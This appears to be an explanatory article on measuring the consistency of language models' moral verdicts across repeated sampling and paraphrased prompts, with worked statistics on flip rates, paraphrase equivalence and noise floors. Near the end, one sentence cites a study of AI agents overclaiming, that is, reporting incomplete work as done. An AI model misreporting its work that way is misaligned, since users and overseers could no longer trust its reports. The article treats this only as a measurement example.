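# Measuring the consistency of AI moral judgments under paraphrase and resampling

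## Verdicts, rewordings and repeated samples

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people ask them moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth or who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. The answer can change when someone repeats the question or rewords it. Researchers who study the consistency of AI moral judgments measure how often this happens and look for the causes. Much of their vocabulary comes from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to check whether a questionnaire would give the same result twice.

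The unit of measurement is the *verdict*, which is the model's answer to a moral question reduced to a category or a number, such as yes or no, "at fault" or "not at fault", or 7 out of 10. Some researchers instruct the model in the prompt (the text it receives) to give only a verdict. Others let the model answer freely, then have a person or a second model sort the reply into a category.

### What one answer is a sample of

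At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The software running the model usually picks one of these pieces at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. A hundred-word reply takes a hundred or more such choices, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies, and some may end in yes while others end in no.

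For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, then, there is a definite probability that the reply will amount to a yes, and another that it will amount to a no. The full set of these probabilities is the model's *verdict distribution* for that prompt. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use the term for AI agents that must either act or hold back. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had already defined the same quantity under the name "action likelihood":

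$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{s \,\in\, c(v)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *v* is a verdict, and *c(v)* is the set of replies *s* that express that verdict. "Yes", "She should" and "I would report him" are different strings, but all three count towards the probability of a yes.

Scherrer and colleagues estimated the distribution by sampling, because nobody can write out every possible reply and some companies do not disclose the probabilities that their models compute. They gave each model the same prompt many times, mapped each reply to one of two actions, and calculated the share of replies for each action. They tested 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, some easy (should a driver stop for a pedestrian?) and some hard (should one help a dying parent who asks for assistance in suicide?). Those models are now outdated, but Libert and colleagues used the same procedure three years later,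 with 100 samples for each version of their main dilemmas.

A single answer is one draw from the verdict distribution, so one yes doesn't reveal whether a model answers yes 95% of the time or 55% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) complain in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that evaluations tend to use one set-up and treat the resulting verdict as a property of the model. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives another reason to distrust a single answer. A model may answer yes to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", in which case neither answer alone reveals its judgment.

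### Asking again and asking differently

*Resampling* means putting the identical prompt to the model again, in a fresh conversation and with the same settings. The agreement among the verdicts that come back is the model's *test-retest stability*. One can also prepare a *paraphrase set*, several wordings of one moral question that are supposed to share a meaning, and look at the agreement across them, which is *paraphrase consistency*. (Whether two wordings ever do ask quite the same moral question is a problem in its own right.)

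Resampling and paraphrase correspond to two forms of reliability in psychology. Test-retest reliability is the consistency of people's answers when they fill in the same questionnaire twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of their answers across two versions of a questionnaire meant to measure the same thing. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) applies both to language models. Lin defines a test-retest study as one that repeats the same prompt in independent runs with the same parameters, and a parallel-forms study as one that compares prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

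A careless set-up can spoil resampling. If the question is repeated in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of its input and may be the reason the two answers agree. Lin therefore asks for separate sessions. He also recommends using a programming interface instead of a chat website, because a website may add stored memories of the user and may not let the researcher choose the exact version of the model. Some research software saves replies and returns them when an identical question comes in, which would make the model look perfectly stable even if it isn't. The retest is still needed when the temperature is set to zero, since small numerical differences and unannounced updates can change the output.

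Retests of people are less controlled than those of models. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had participants judge the same acts in a series of dilemmas three times, 6–8 days apart. According to a blog post on the study, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), ratings from the first two rounds correlated at .66, and in about 14% of cases a participant made a judgment in one round but not in the other. A person who comes back after a week may remember the first answer, have thought the matter over, or be in a worse mood. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists memory, mood and context among the sources of noise in human retests that have no counterpart when a model starts each conversation afresh. Resampling a model mostly measures the randomness of text generation, so equal percentages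 for people and models would not mean that their judgments had varied for the same reasons.

Reliability figures for human respondents usually describe a test across a population, whereas those for language models often describe a single respondent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that unreliability can then come from a badly designed test or from randomness in the respondent itself.

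Paraphrase consistency has a human counterpart in research on framing effects, which are changes in people's moral judgments when the same case is described differently. Most experimenters gave one description to one group and another to a second group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such designs alone cannot accurately estimate the size of the effect, so they showed the different framings to the same people. This is easier with a language model, because a researcher can give the same model every wording, as often as the budget allows, without one answer affecting the next.

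The rewording and resampling tests can give different results, and a study that runs only one of them may mislead. Testing a rewording also means drawing a new sample from the model, so a verdict that changes may have changed by chance rather than because of the new wording. Before rewording anything, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, three times each through four models. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of the dilemmas. DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%, which means its verdicts varied on roughly one dilemma in seven even though the text was unchanged.

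### Why measure consistency without an answer key

Most tests of AI systems compare the output with a list of correct answers. Such a list exists for arithmetic but not for moral dilemmas that divide thoughtful people, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness undefined for these dilemmas. Consistency can be tested without a list, by comparing the model's answers with one another.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general way to test a model without knowing the true answers. If several questions are related in a way that forces a relation among their true answers, one can check whether the model's answers satisfy that relation. For example, a mirrored chess position, with the players' colours swapped to match, must be worth as much as the original. The paper also examines bail decisions, where GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes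 more likely to grant bail when the suspect had more crimes on record. Rewording is the simplest such check, since questions with the same meaning should get the same verdict.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists and is merely unknown, a premise that a moral philosopher may want to reject. Libert and colleagues do not rely on it. They argue that people disagree about which values an AI system ought to follow, and that there may be no correct choice among these values. But whichever values one picks, the system can follow them only if its verdicts depend on the features of the situation that those values make relevant. A system whose verdict depends on the choice of synonyms fails by everybody's standard. They call this requirement a floor for alignment (the project of making AI systems act on human values or intentions), as opposed to a target. Their argument seems better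 suited to moral questions, since a utilitarian, a Kantian and a sceptic about moral truth could all accept it. It does not depend on whether a verdict that shifts is also mistaken.

Measuring consistency is also useful because people who ask a chatbot for advice usually ask once, in whatever words come to mind. If rewording the question or asking again would have produced the opposite advice, that is worth knowing, whichever advice is right.

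A good score on a consistency test proves much less than a bad one, because a model that answered no to every question would pass. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own method detects failures of robustness more reliably than it certifies success. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training cut from 14.3% to 6.6% the share of verdicts that flipped when the answer options changed places, but the model's tendency to side with whoever told the story hardly changed. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, restates an old point from psychometrics, that a measure can be no more valid than it is reliable but can be reliable without being valid, as when a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives a perfectly stable reading that tells you little about the water.

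In the narrow sense used here, a model is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it is asked the same moral question about the same facts. To hold coherent principles, a model must also apply the commitments of one ethical stance without contradiction across related cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tests for this wider property.

### Two models that say yes equally often

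An example helps to distinguish the sources of instability. Dana, an accounts clerk, discovers that a colleague has claimed expenses for trips he never made. The sums are small, he has a sick child, and he would probably lose his job. Should Dana report him? Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of this question that differ only in vocabulary and sentence structure, then asks each of two models every wording ten times.

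| Wording | Model A: yes out of 10 | Model B: yes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 29 of 50 (58%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The dilemma, the models and the counts are fictitious. Each count stands for an exact probability, so 9 out of 10 means that model A has a 0.9 chance of answering yes to that wording. In real data, ten draws leave a good deal of doubt about the underlying rate.

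Both models answer yes 58% of the time, but a report that gave only this number would miss how differently their answers vary. Model A's verdict depends on the wording. It nearly always answers that Dana should report her colleague under wording 1, and that she should not under wording 4. Model B answers yes at nearly the same rate under every wording, but asking it the same question again may well produce the other verdict.

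A researcher who resampled only wording 1 would conclude that model A firmly favoured reporting, and more samples would only strengthen that impression. Libert and colleagues found this problem in real models. With 100 samples they could estimate the verdict rate for one wording fairly precisely, but for several models the rates for five paraphrases spread about ten times as widely as that precision would suggest. Conversely, a researcher who put each of the five wordings to model B once would probably get mixed answers and could easily blame the wordings by mistake.

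Even the figure of 58% depends on giving each wording equal weight. Scherrer and colleagues did the same when they averaged over their question forms, and they note that the weights are up to the analyst. If most users phrased the question like wording 4, model A would mostly advise silence, while model B's advice would change little.

The experiment by Libert and colleagues is the closest real counterpart to the example. They gave nine recent models three dilemmas, each at five levels of severity and in five paraphrases. In one dilemma, a customer of a financial service asks an AI agent a direct question about data policy, but the agent's instructions favour sending a link. Six of the nine models scored very low on "decisiveness" in this dilemma because their disclosure rates clustered around one half. Libert and colleagues compute this score from the rate averaged over the five paraphrases.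 Model A's average is also near one half, although nine in ten of its answers to any one wording are the same. The low scores therefore do not establish their interpretation that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time, which would make all six models resemble model B. Only their separate score for stability across paraphrases can distinguish the two kinds of model.

It is not yet clear how common models like A are. At one severity level of one dilemma, Libert and colleagues found that the verdict rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested the same model on ten pairs of paraphrases and got matching verdicts on all ten, or on nine when the model reasoned before it answered. Four other recent models matched on nine or ten. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is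 about twenty points either way. Both results could well be right, because the 99-point difference was the largest of fifteen comparisons for that model, on dilemmas with two defensible courses of action.

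## When two wordings ask the same moral question

A change of verdict between two paraphrases counts against a model only if both ask the same question. Suppose a paraphrase of Dana's dilemma changes "claimed expenses for trips he never made" to "made mistakes in his expense claims". A model that answers yes to the original and no to the paraphrase is judging fraud differently from carelessness, as most people would. Other cases are harder to judge, partly because researchers may mean different things when they call two prompts equivalent.

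### Three standards of equivalence

One standard, taken from logic, is that two statements have the *same truth conditions* if no possible situation would make one true and the other false. "He has a sick child" and "His child is ill" meet this standard. Questions are neither true nor false, but one can compare the statements that answering yes would affirm, along with the descriptions of the case.

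A different standard requires the *same morally relevant facts*. The wordings may describe different situations, as long as the differences don't affect the verdict. If Dana becomes Priya and works in payroll, the truth conditions change, but hardly anyone would change the advice. Libert and colleagues rely on this standard in a side experiment. They took a published scenario in which an AI agent can trade on inside information and varied the names of the AI system, company, manager and stock; the formatting; the names of the agent's software tools; and the wording, while keeping the decision and its trade-offs fixed. They drew 300 samples per version from each model and report that each kind of change affected verdicts on its own.

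This standard is hard to apply because someone has to decide which facts matter, and that is partly a moral question. Even changing a name can matter if the new one suggests a different sex or religion. If the colleague's sick child becomes a sick dog, people will disagree about how much the moral question has changed.

Wordings can also differ in what they imply, so a further standard is that they share the *same implied context*. "Should Dana report him?" and "Should Dana really report him?" arguably have the same truth conditions, but the second suggests that the speaker doubts Dana should. Lin describes a related problem in experiments on language models. When a researcher changes one thing in a prompt, the model may infer that other, unstated things have changed too. Spelling out the background only partly solves this, because the model can give a fact extra weight just because the prompt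 states it explicitly.

None of these standards is simply a stricter version of another. Changing Dana to Priya alters the truth conditions but not the morally relevant facts. The word "really" leaves the truth conditions roughly the same, but it changes the relevant facts a wording conveys if the speaker's doubt is a hint about them. The phrase "semantically equivalent prompts", common in this literature, leaves unclear which standard the researcher meant. To test the claim that a verdict should depend only on features that somebody's values make relevant, it seems right to use wordings that convey the same morally relevant facts. These must include the facts a wording implies, since a sensible adviser would consider them too.

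### Pairs that divide the standards

"Kill" and "let die" often describe different acts, such as pushing a child into a pond and walking past a child who has fallen in. The two wordings then have different truth conditions, but whether the morally relevant facts differ depends on one's ethics. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their outcomes, will say the distinction doesn't matter in itself if the child drowns either way. Many other philosophers think it matters a great deal. In other cases, people disagree about which verb describes a single act, as when a doctor switches off a ventilator at the patient's request. People who think the doctor merely allows the illness to take its course will say that "kill" is false here.

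A researcher who puts "kill" and "let die" in the same paraphrase set sides with utilitarians, perhaps unintentionally, and will score a model as inconsistent for drawing a distinction that many moral philosophers defend. The pair is useful for finding out whether a model draws that distinction, but it does not belong in a consistency test.

"They should do A" and "They should not refuse to do A" seem closer in meaning, but they can still differ, because refusing normally requires that somebody has asked. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) give this pair as an example and say that a model which agrees with one and disagrees with the other has failed a test of invariance. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing if Dana's manager has asked her to name the colleague. But if nobody has asked her, she can keep quiet without refusing, and a person could consistently hold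 that she may keep quiet now but should not refuse if asked.

Changing a story from first-person to third-person narration changes the implied context, even if every event stays the same. When the narrator is "I", readers know that one of the parties is telling the story and have some reason to wonder what that party left out, whereas they may take an account about "she" as settled. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that about a quarter of verdicts flipped under their point-of-view changes. They interpret narrative perspective as a cue to the social situation and do not treat the flips as plain noise.

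Their set-up also shows that one rewrite can easily change two things. The original forum posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" rewrite, which removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", changed only the setting of the question. The third-person rewrite, which called the narrator "the main person", changed both the setting and the grammatical person. To isolate the effect of narration, one would have to compare the two rewrites with each other.

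Deleting a minor sentence changes a story's truth conditions, because the shortened story is true whenever the full one is but could also be true of a case in which the missing detail was different. Whether the morally relevant facts survive depends on the sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed the deletion of one sentence amounting to at most a tenth of the text, from posts of at least 1,000 characters. Even in the shortest posts, that limit leaves room for a detail that is not minor, such as "He had already apologised twice and offered to pay". Deleting an irrelevant detail can also affect the implied context, because people tend to mention what they think matters.

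### Agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not"

Elkins and Chun built a test around polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. They wrote 14 ethical scenarios in seven fields, including medicine, finance and war, and used a template to write four proposals for each. They asked the model to agree or disagree with one proposal at a time, and repeated each version thirty times. In one scenario, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has just worked at a business that would be easy to burgle.

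To compare answers across the proposals, Elkins and Chun convert each answer into an endorsement or a rejection of the underlying action. Agreeing that the family should rob the store counts as an endorsement, and so does disagreeing that they should not. The percentages below are averages over all the scenarios.

| Proposal, as worded for the repairman | Answer scored as endorsement | US commercial models | Small open-source models |
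|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery." | agree | 25% | 29% |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." | disagree | 40% | 80% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store." | agree | 34% | 46% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." | disagree | 61% | 97% |

For each model and scenario they then take the highest endorsement rate among the four proposals and subtract the lowest:

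$$\text{SVI} = \max_{f} P(f) - \min_{f} P(f)$$

Here *P(f)* is the share of runs in which the model endorsed the action under proposal *f*, and SVI stands for Syntactic Variation Index. The index is 0 if the endorsement rate is the same under every proposal and 1 if the model always endorses the action under one proposal and never under another. The average across 23 models was 0.52. Small open-source models averaged 0.81, and American and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36. Some of this variation is due to chance. If a model's true endorsement rate were 50% under all four proposals, thirty runs of each would still produce an average index of about 0.19 (own calculation), just under the 0.2 below which Elkins and Chun call a model robust.

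The scoring rule's weak point is that it converts disagreement with "they should not do A" into agreement with "they should do A", when it implies only that they may do A. Logicians who study obligation treat these as different claims, and so do ordinary speakers. Most people would disagree that you should become a vegetarian chef and would also disagree that you should not. A model that consistently regarded an action as permitted but not required would likewise disagree with both wordings. The rule would count it as rejecting the action in one case and endorsing it in the other, and would give this coherent opinion an index of 1, the worst possible. This may explain why a choice between values and income was among the scenarios with the highest index, since many people would leave that decision to the person concerned.

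Before the conversion, the open-source models disagreed with the four proposals in 71%, 80%, 54% and 97% of runs, in the order of the table (own calculation). They mostly disagreed with whatever the prompt proposed. Elkins and Chun favour the explanation that the models fail to process the word "not". A model that ignored "not" altogether would disagree with the second proposal as often as with the first, in 71% of runs, which is not far from the 80% observed. But a general habit of disagreeing would produce much the same pattern, and so would the view that these desperate acts are permissible. Offering three answers (required, permitted and forbidden) could separate these explanations.

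This does not explain every flip. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, so a model can pass by taking a firm side in each scenario. Elkins and Chun concede that their proposals may differ in what they imply, since "should not X" suggests that somebody was considering X. The safest reading is that a high index shows some sensitivity to polarity, part of which may be legitimate.

### Rewording the instruction

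A typical test prompt contains a story and instructions for answering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call changes to the story "content perturbations" and changes to the instructions "protocol perturbations." Rewording the instructions leaves the moral facts unchanged, but the model may then fail to do the task as intended.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examined this with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In each dilemma, the respondent chooses the better of two outcomes. An earlier study by Takemoto had given language models tens of thousands of these dilemmas and calculated their apparent preferences, such as for sparing people over pets or the young over the old. Oh and Demberg reproduced the results for LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case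 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the preferences reversed.

Two things together caused the reversal. With the new labels, whenever the model gave a usable answer, it almost always chose (B), whatever (B) contained. This alone should have produced no apparent preferences if each kind of outcome had appeared equally often in both positions, but Takemoto's program distributed them unevenly. By Oh and Demberg's count, sparing more people was the first option in 6,256 of 8,342 comparisons of number, and sparing humans over pets was the second option about three times out of four. A model that always picks the second option will therefore appear to prefer humans to pets, women to men, the young to the old, and fewer survivors to more, even though its choices don't depend on any of these differences.

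Lin describes the reversal right after tests of GPT models, which could give the impression that GPT models showed it. Oh and Demberg tested their rewordings only on open models, and the near-total reversal occurred in the small LLaMa2.

They then generated balanced dilemmas and tried more variants of the prompt. The table gives results for LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model they tested with reworded prompts, which is also old by now. The middle column shows how often an answer differed from the answer to the original prompt. The right-hand column covers 1,072 dilemmas that differed only in whether humans or pets would survive. It uses a stricter rule, under which a dilemma counts as flipped unless the original prompt, the variant, and the variant with (A) and (B) labels all led to the same choice.

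| Change to the prompt | All dilemmas | Humans or pets only |
|---|---|---|
| "Case 2" label printed before "Case 1" | 37% | 54% |
| The two outcomes swap places | 19% | 4% |
| Double bars between sections | 11% | 5% |
| Triple hash signs between sections | 11% | 7% |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 11% | 4% |
| "Never ever start your response with 'I'" | 12% | 6% |
| "better for you" in place of "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 31% |

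Over all dilemmas, the "better for you" wording in the last row flipped only slightly more verdicts than changes of punctuation did. But in choices between humans and pets, where the model was otherwise quite consistent, it flipped five to eight times as many (own calculation). A natural explanation is that "better for you" asks a different question. An outcome can be better as a policy for driverless cars and make no difference to the respondent, particularly if the respondent is a language model. Oh and Demberg list this wording among the changes that should not affect the answer, but judging by their own table, it probably does not belong there.

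The top row needs another explanation, because swapping the labels doesn't change the question. Oh and Demberg suspect that the models had rarely seen a list that begins with its second label. They support this with a control experiment in which one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody. The 70B model chose correctly almost every time with the "Case" labels, even in the reversed order. With "(B)" printed before "(A)", its accuracy fell to 79%. Errors on such an easy choice are weak evidence about a model's values. When changing the instructions flips a model's answer to a dilemma, an easy control like this shows whether the model could still do the task.

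The 11% figures also have no baseline. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and do not report how often repeating the original prompt changed the answer, so some of those flips may have come from random sampling rather than the double bars.

Instruction tests and scenario tests address different concerns. Labels and answer formats matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a published survey of AI values, because the survey depends on them. They matter less to someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister, since that question won't include labels like "Case 1". A single "prompt sensitivity" figure that pools both kinds of change is hard to apply to either person.

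### How researchers build a paraphrase set

Most projects now start by asking a language model for candidate paraphrases. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 questions from an existing collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots, and had Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time, write five paraphrases of each. The prompt gave one worked example and asked for concise paraphrases that kept the meaning. They chose Vicuna after looking over its output. The resulting 50,000 questions form the Moral Consistency Corpus, which they use to calculate a consistency score for free-form answers.

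Asking a paraphraser to be concise can change the question. Bonagiri and colleagues use the example "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" elsewhere in their prompts. A paraphraser might shorten this to "Is a losing battle ever worth fighting?" (an invented example). The original presupposes that fighting is sometimes worth it, which the shorter version leaves open. "Never" therefore answers the shorter version directly but rejects the premise of the original.

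After generating paraphrases, Bonagiri and colleagues kept only those with a ParaScore above 0.8. ParaScore is an automatic measure that combines closeness in meaning with difference in wording, so a paraphrase that strays far from the original meaning or merely copies the original should score low. Because ParaScore is a single number, a borderline score does not show which of the two qualities a paraphrase lacks.

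Automatic similarity is a poor guide in moral cases, where one word can change the judgment. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) used 30 pairs of sentences that look almost alike but mean different things. In one pair, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him", and in another, someone campaigns to release "wrongfully" or "rightfully" convicted prisoners. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered sentences on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Changing a sentence's meaning moved its average human rating by 2.20 points, but moved the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by only 0.42. For example, the model rated cutting off the beard to shave the elder almost as harshly as doing it to shame him.

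A model that is not sensitive enough to meaning will give steady verdicts across paraphrases, but also across sentences that mean different things. A consistency test therefore needs to pair each paraphrase set with nearly identical sentences whose verdict ought to change. The model should get credit for consistency only if its verdict changes on those sentences.

People can give similar verdicts on different moral questions, so a researcher cannot validate a paraphrase by checking that people's verdicts stay the same. In Schröder and colleagues' ratings, people rated driving "an hour" out of one's way for a friend at 3.14 and driving "a second" out of one's way at 3.01, though these are clearly different favours. The ratings therefore don't show which pairs people regard as equivalent.

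A stricter automatic check tests for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers can convert each question into a statement, give both to a model trained to recognise entailment, and keep the pair only if each statement entails the other. If it works, this check would catch "shave" and "shame", and also the deleted sentence, where entailment holds in only one direction. Because it requires both statements to be true under the same conditions, it would also reject the change from Dana to Priya, which a moral test can safely keep. It would tend to pass "Should Dana really report him?", even though that wording hints at an answer. It also relies on a language model to handle negation, which such models are known to make mistakes with. Bonagiri and colleagues do not describe such a check for their paraphrases, nor do van Nuenen and Sachdeva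 for their edits.

Elkins and Chun used templates instead of model-written paraphrases. The templates put the same words in the same places each time, so no paraphraser can drop a fact or soften a verb. But a mistake in the template's logic, such as equating "not forbidden" with "required", affects every scenario at once. A paraphraser's errors are scattered, and reading a sample may reveal some of them.

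The last step is for people to read a sample of the paraphrases, and projects often do little of this. Bonagiri and colleagues warn users of the corpus that people did not fully check the paraphrases. Their human annotators, who agreed closely with one another, compared the models' answers rather than the questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check a hundred of their model-written edits, and 94% passed on every point. They also excluded the model that wrote the edits from the group that judged them, in case it favoured its own prose.

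There is even less evidence on diversity. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) reports how similar the paraphrased questions were to one another in an early version of the corpus, which had ten paraphrases per question. They averaged 0.114 out of 1 on BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and 0.748 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context. The wording therefore varied a good deal, but these averages don't describe the worst pairs. They also can't show whether the paraphrases vary in the way that users' questions do. People who ask about a quarrel differ in spelling, length, anger and candour, and a model told to be concise is unlikely to reproduce much of that.

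None of these projects reports asking ordinary readers whether two wordings pose the same moral question. The closest is the checklist used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva's two reviewers. An informative study would show people both texts without saying which is the original, and ask whether a reasonable person could answer them differently. Until somebody does this for a large paraphrase set, researchers can only guess what share of the pairs in most published tests is faulty.

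### How faulty pairs inflate a score

A guess is enough to work out how much damage faulty pairs might do. Let *q* be the share of pairs that differ in meaning, *h* the flip rate on those faulty pairs, and *f* the flip rate on the sound ones. The flip rate that the researcher observes is

$$F = (1-q)\,f + q\,h$$

Suppose that 6% of pairs differ in meaning and that half of those flip. The term *qh* is then 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the faulty pairs add 3 percentage points to the flip rate. A model that never flipped on a true paraphrase would score 3%. One with an observed flip rate of 8% would have a rate of about 5.3% on the sound pairs, and well over a third of its recorded flips would come from faulty ones. (These and the following figures are own calculations.)

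The 6% is the share of audited edits that failed at least one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's checks. It is a pessimistic figure to use, because the reviewers found that all hundred edits preserved the core moral conflict, and the failures were small, such as a shift of tone or an oddly placed sentence. But a hundred edits is a small sample. Six failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 12%, and finding no changed conflicts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

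Faulty pairs distort the measured flip rate most when models are consistent. If the true flip rate is 20%, the same contamination raises it only to 21.8%, since some of the faulty pairs would have flipped anyway. If the true rate is 1%, the observed rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. As models become more consistent, a paraphrase set that was good enough to reveal inconsistency in older models may produce flips that come mostly from its faulty pairs.

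Contamination also lowers the scores of careful models more, because they are more likely to change their verdict when a faulty pair changes the meaning. Suppose one model changes its verdict on 80% of the faulty pairs, and another, which barely registers the difference between "shame" and "shave", does so on 10%. If 6% of all pairs are faulty, they lower the first model's consistency score by 4.8 points and the second's by 0.6. The more careful model will therefore score lower even if both are equally consistent on true paraphrases.

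Faulty paraphrases distort scores based on a whole paraphrase set more than scores based on pairs. If an original question has five paraphrases, each with an independent 6% chance of being faulty, 27% of such sets will contain at least one faulty paraphrase. If each faulty paraphrase has an even chance of changing the verdict, a perfectly consistent model will give differing verdicts on about 14% of sets. The gap between the highest and lowest rate in a set, which Elkins and Chun use, has the same weakness, because a single faulty paraphrase can determine it.

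Low diversity has the opposite effect and makes the flip rate look too low. If 30% of pairs are near copies on which the verdict never flips, a model with a flip rate of 20% on the remaining pairs will score 14%. A filter that demands more similarity in meaning will usually leave a larger share of near copies, so tightening it may remove the error from pairs that differ in meaning but add the error from low diversity. Researchers can tell whether their score is too high or too low by hand-checking the pairs on which the verdict flipped, where pairs that differ in meaning will be concentrated, and a random sample of the pairs on which it held.

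## Flip rates and the sampling noise inside them

The most common measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which two verdicts differ. Researchers choose the comparisons in different ways, and their choice affects how much sampling noise the rate includes. Two models with the same published flip rate may therefore differ considerably in consistency.

### Three ways to count a flip

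Measuring flips takes the fewest queries when the researcher asks the original question once, as a baseline, and each rewording once. The researcher counts a flip whenever the verdict on a rewording differs from the baseline verdict. Both verdicts are random draws, so either may differ from the model's usual answer.

A researcher can also ask the original wording several times and compare the rewordings with the most common baseline answer, or modal verdict. This gives a steadier reference, but the verdict on each rewording still comes from a single sample.

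Counting *all pairs* does away with the baseline. The researcher takes every pair of wordings in the paraphrase set, draws a verdict for each, and reports the share of pairs that disagree. If the model answers yes with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under another, the chance that a pair disagrees is

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$$

which is the chance of a yes and then a no, plus the chance of a no and then a yes.

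In Dana's dilemma, model A had a 0.9 chance of answering yes under three wordings and a 0.1 chance under the other two. Model B had a 0.6 chance under four wordings and a 0.5 chance under the fifth. The rules give these flip rates (own calculation):

| Verdicts compared with | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to wording 1 | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| One answer to wording 4 | 0.660 | 0.485 |
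| The most common answer to wording 1 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Each other, over all pairs of wordings | 0.564 | 0.488 |

Model A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.66 if the researcher happened to write wording 4 first and treats it as the original. Counting all pairs avoids this dependence on the baseline because it is equivalent to averaging over the five possible baselines. Model B looks steadier when its answers are compared with its most common answer, but only because the reference no longer varies.

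None of the rules separates the two models well, although only model A's verdict depends much on the wording.

### What resampling alone would produce

The researcher still needs the flip rate without any rewording, usually called the noise floor. For a yes/no verdict, two answers to the identical prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. This averages 0.18 for model A and 0.484 for model B over the five wordings. Subtracting it from the disagreement across wordings leaves an excess of 0.384 for model A and 0.004 for model B, a difference that the raw flip rates hid.

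The excess has a simple meaning. For any two wordings, the disagreement between them minus the average disagreement within them is exactly

$$(p_1-p_2)^2$$

the squared difference between the two rates of answering yes. Because of the square, small shifts almost vanish. Model B answers yes ten percentage points less often under wording 5, which some users would care about, but each pair that includes wording 5 has an excess of only 0.01. Taking the square root of the average excess brings it back to a readable scale, as a typical gap of 62 points between model A's wordings and 6 points between model B's (own calculation).

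The subtraction works only if the researcher computes the floor with the same rule as the flip rate. Some researchers instead ask the baseline question three times and report how often the three verdicts are not unanimous. That share is $1-p^3-q^3 = 3pq$, where *q* is the chance of a no. A new answer to the same prompt differs from one earlier answer with probability $2pq$, and from the most common of three earlier answers with probability $pq(1+4pq)$. The table shows how much these three probabilities differ (own calculation).

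| Chance of a yes | Differs from one earlier answer | Differs from the most common of three | Three answers not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.2% | 27.0% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 26.2% | 48.0% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The gap widens as the number of repeats grows, because each extra answer is another chance to break unanimity. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has figures that show the gap, though not for moral verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly AI agents had reported incomplete work, giving eight verdicts on each of 774 cases. The eight verdicts were not unanimous in 8.9% of cases, but a single verdict differed from the majority only about 2.3% of the time. Using the larger figure as the floor for flips against a majority verdict would overstate the noise almost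 fourfold.

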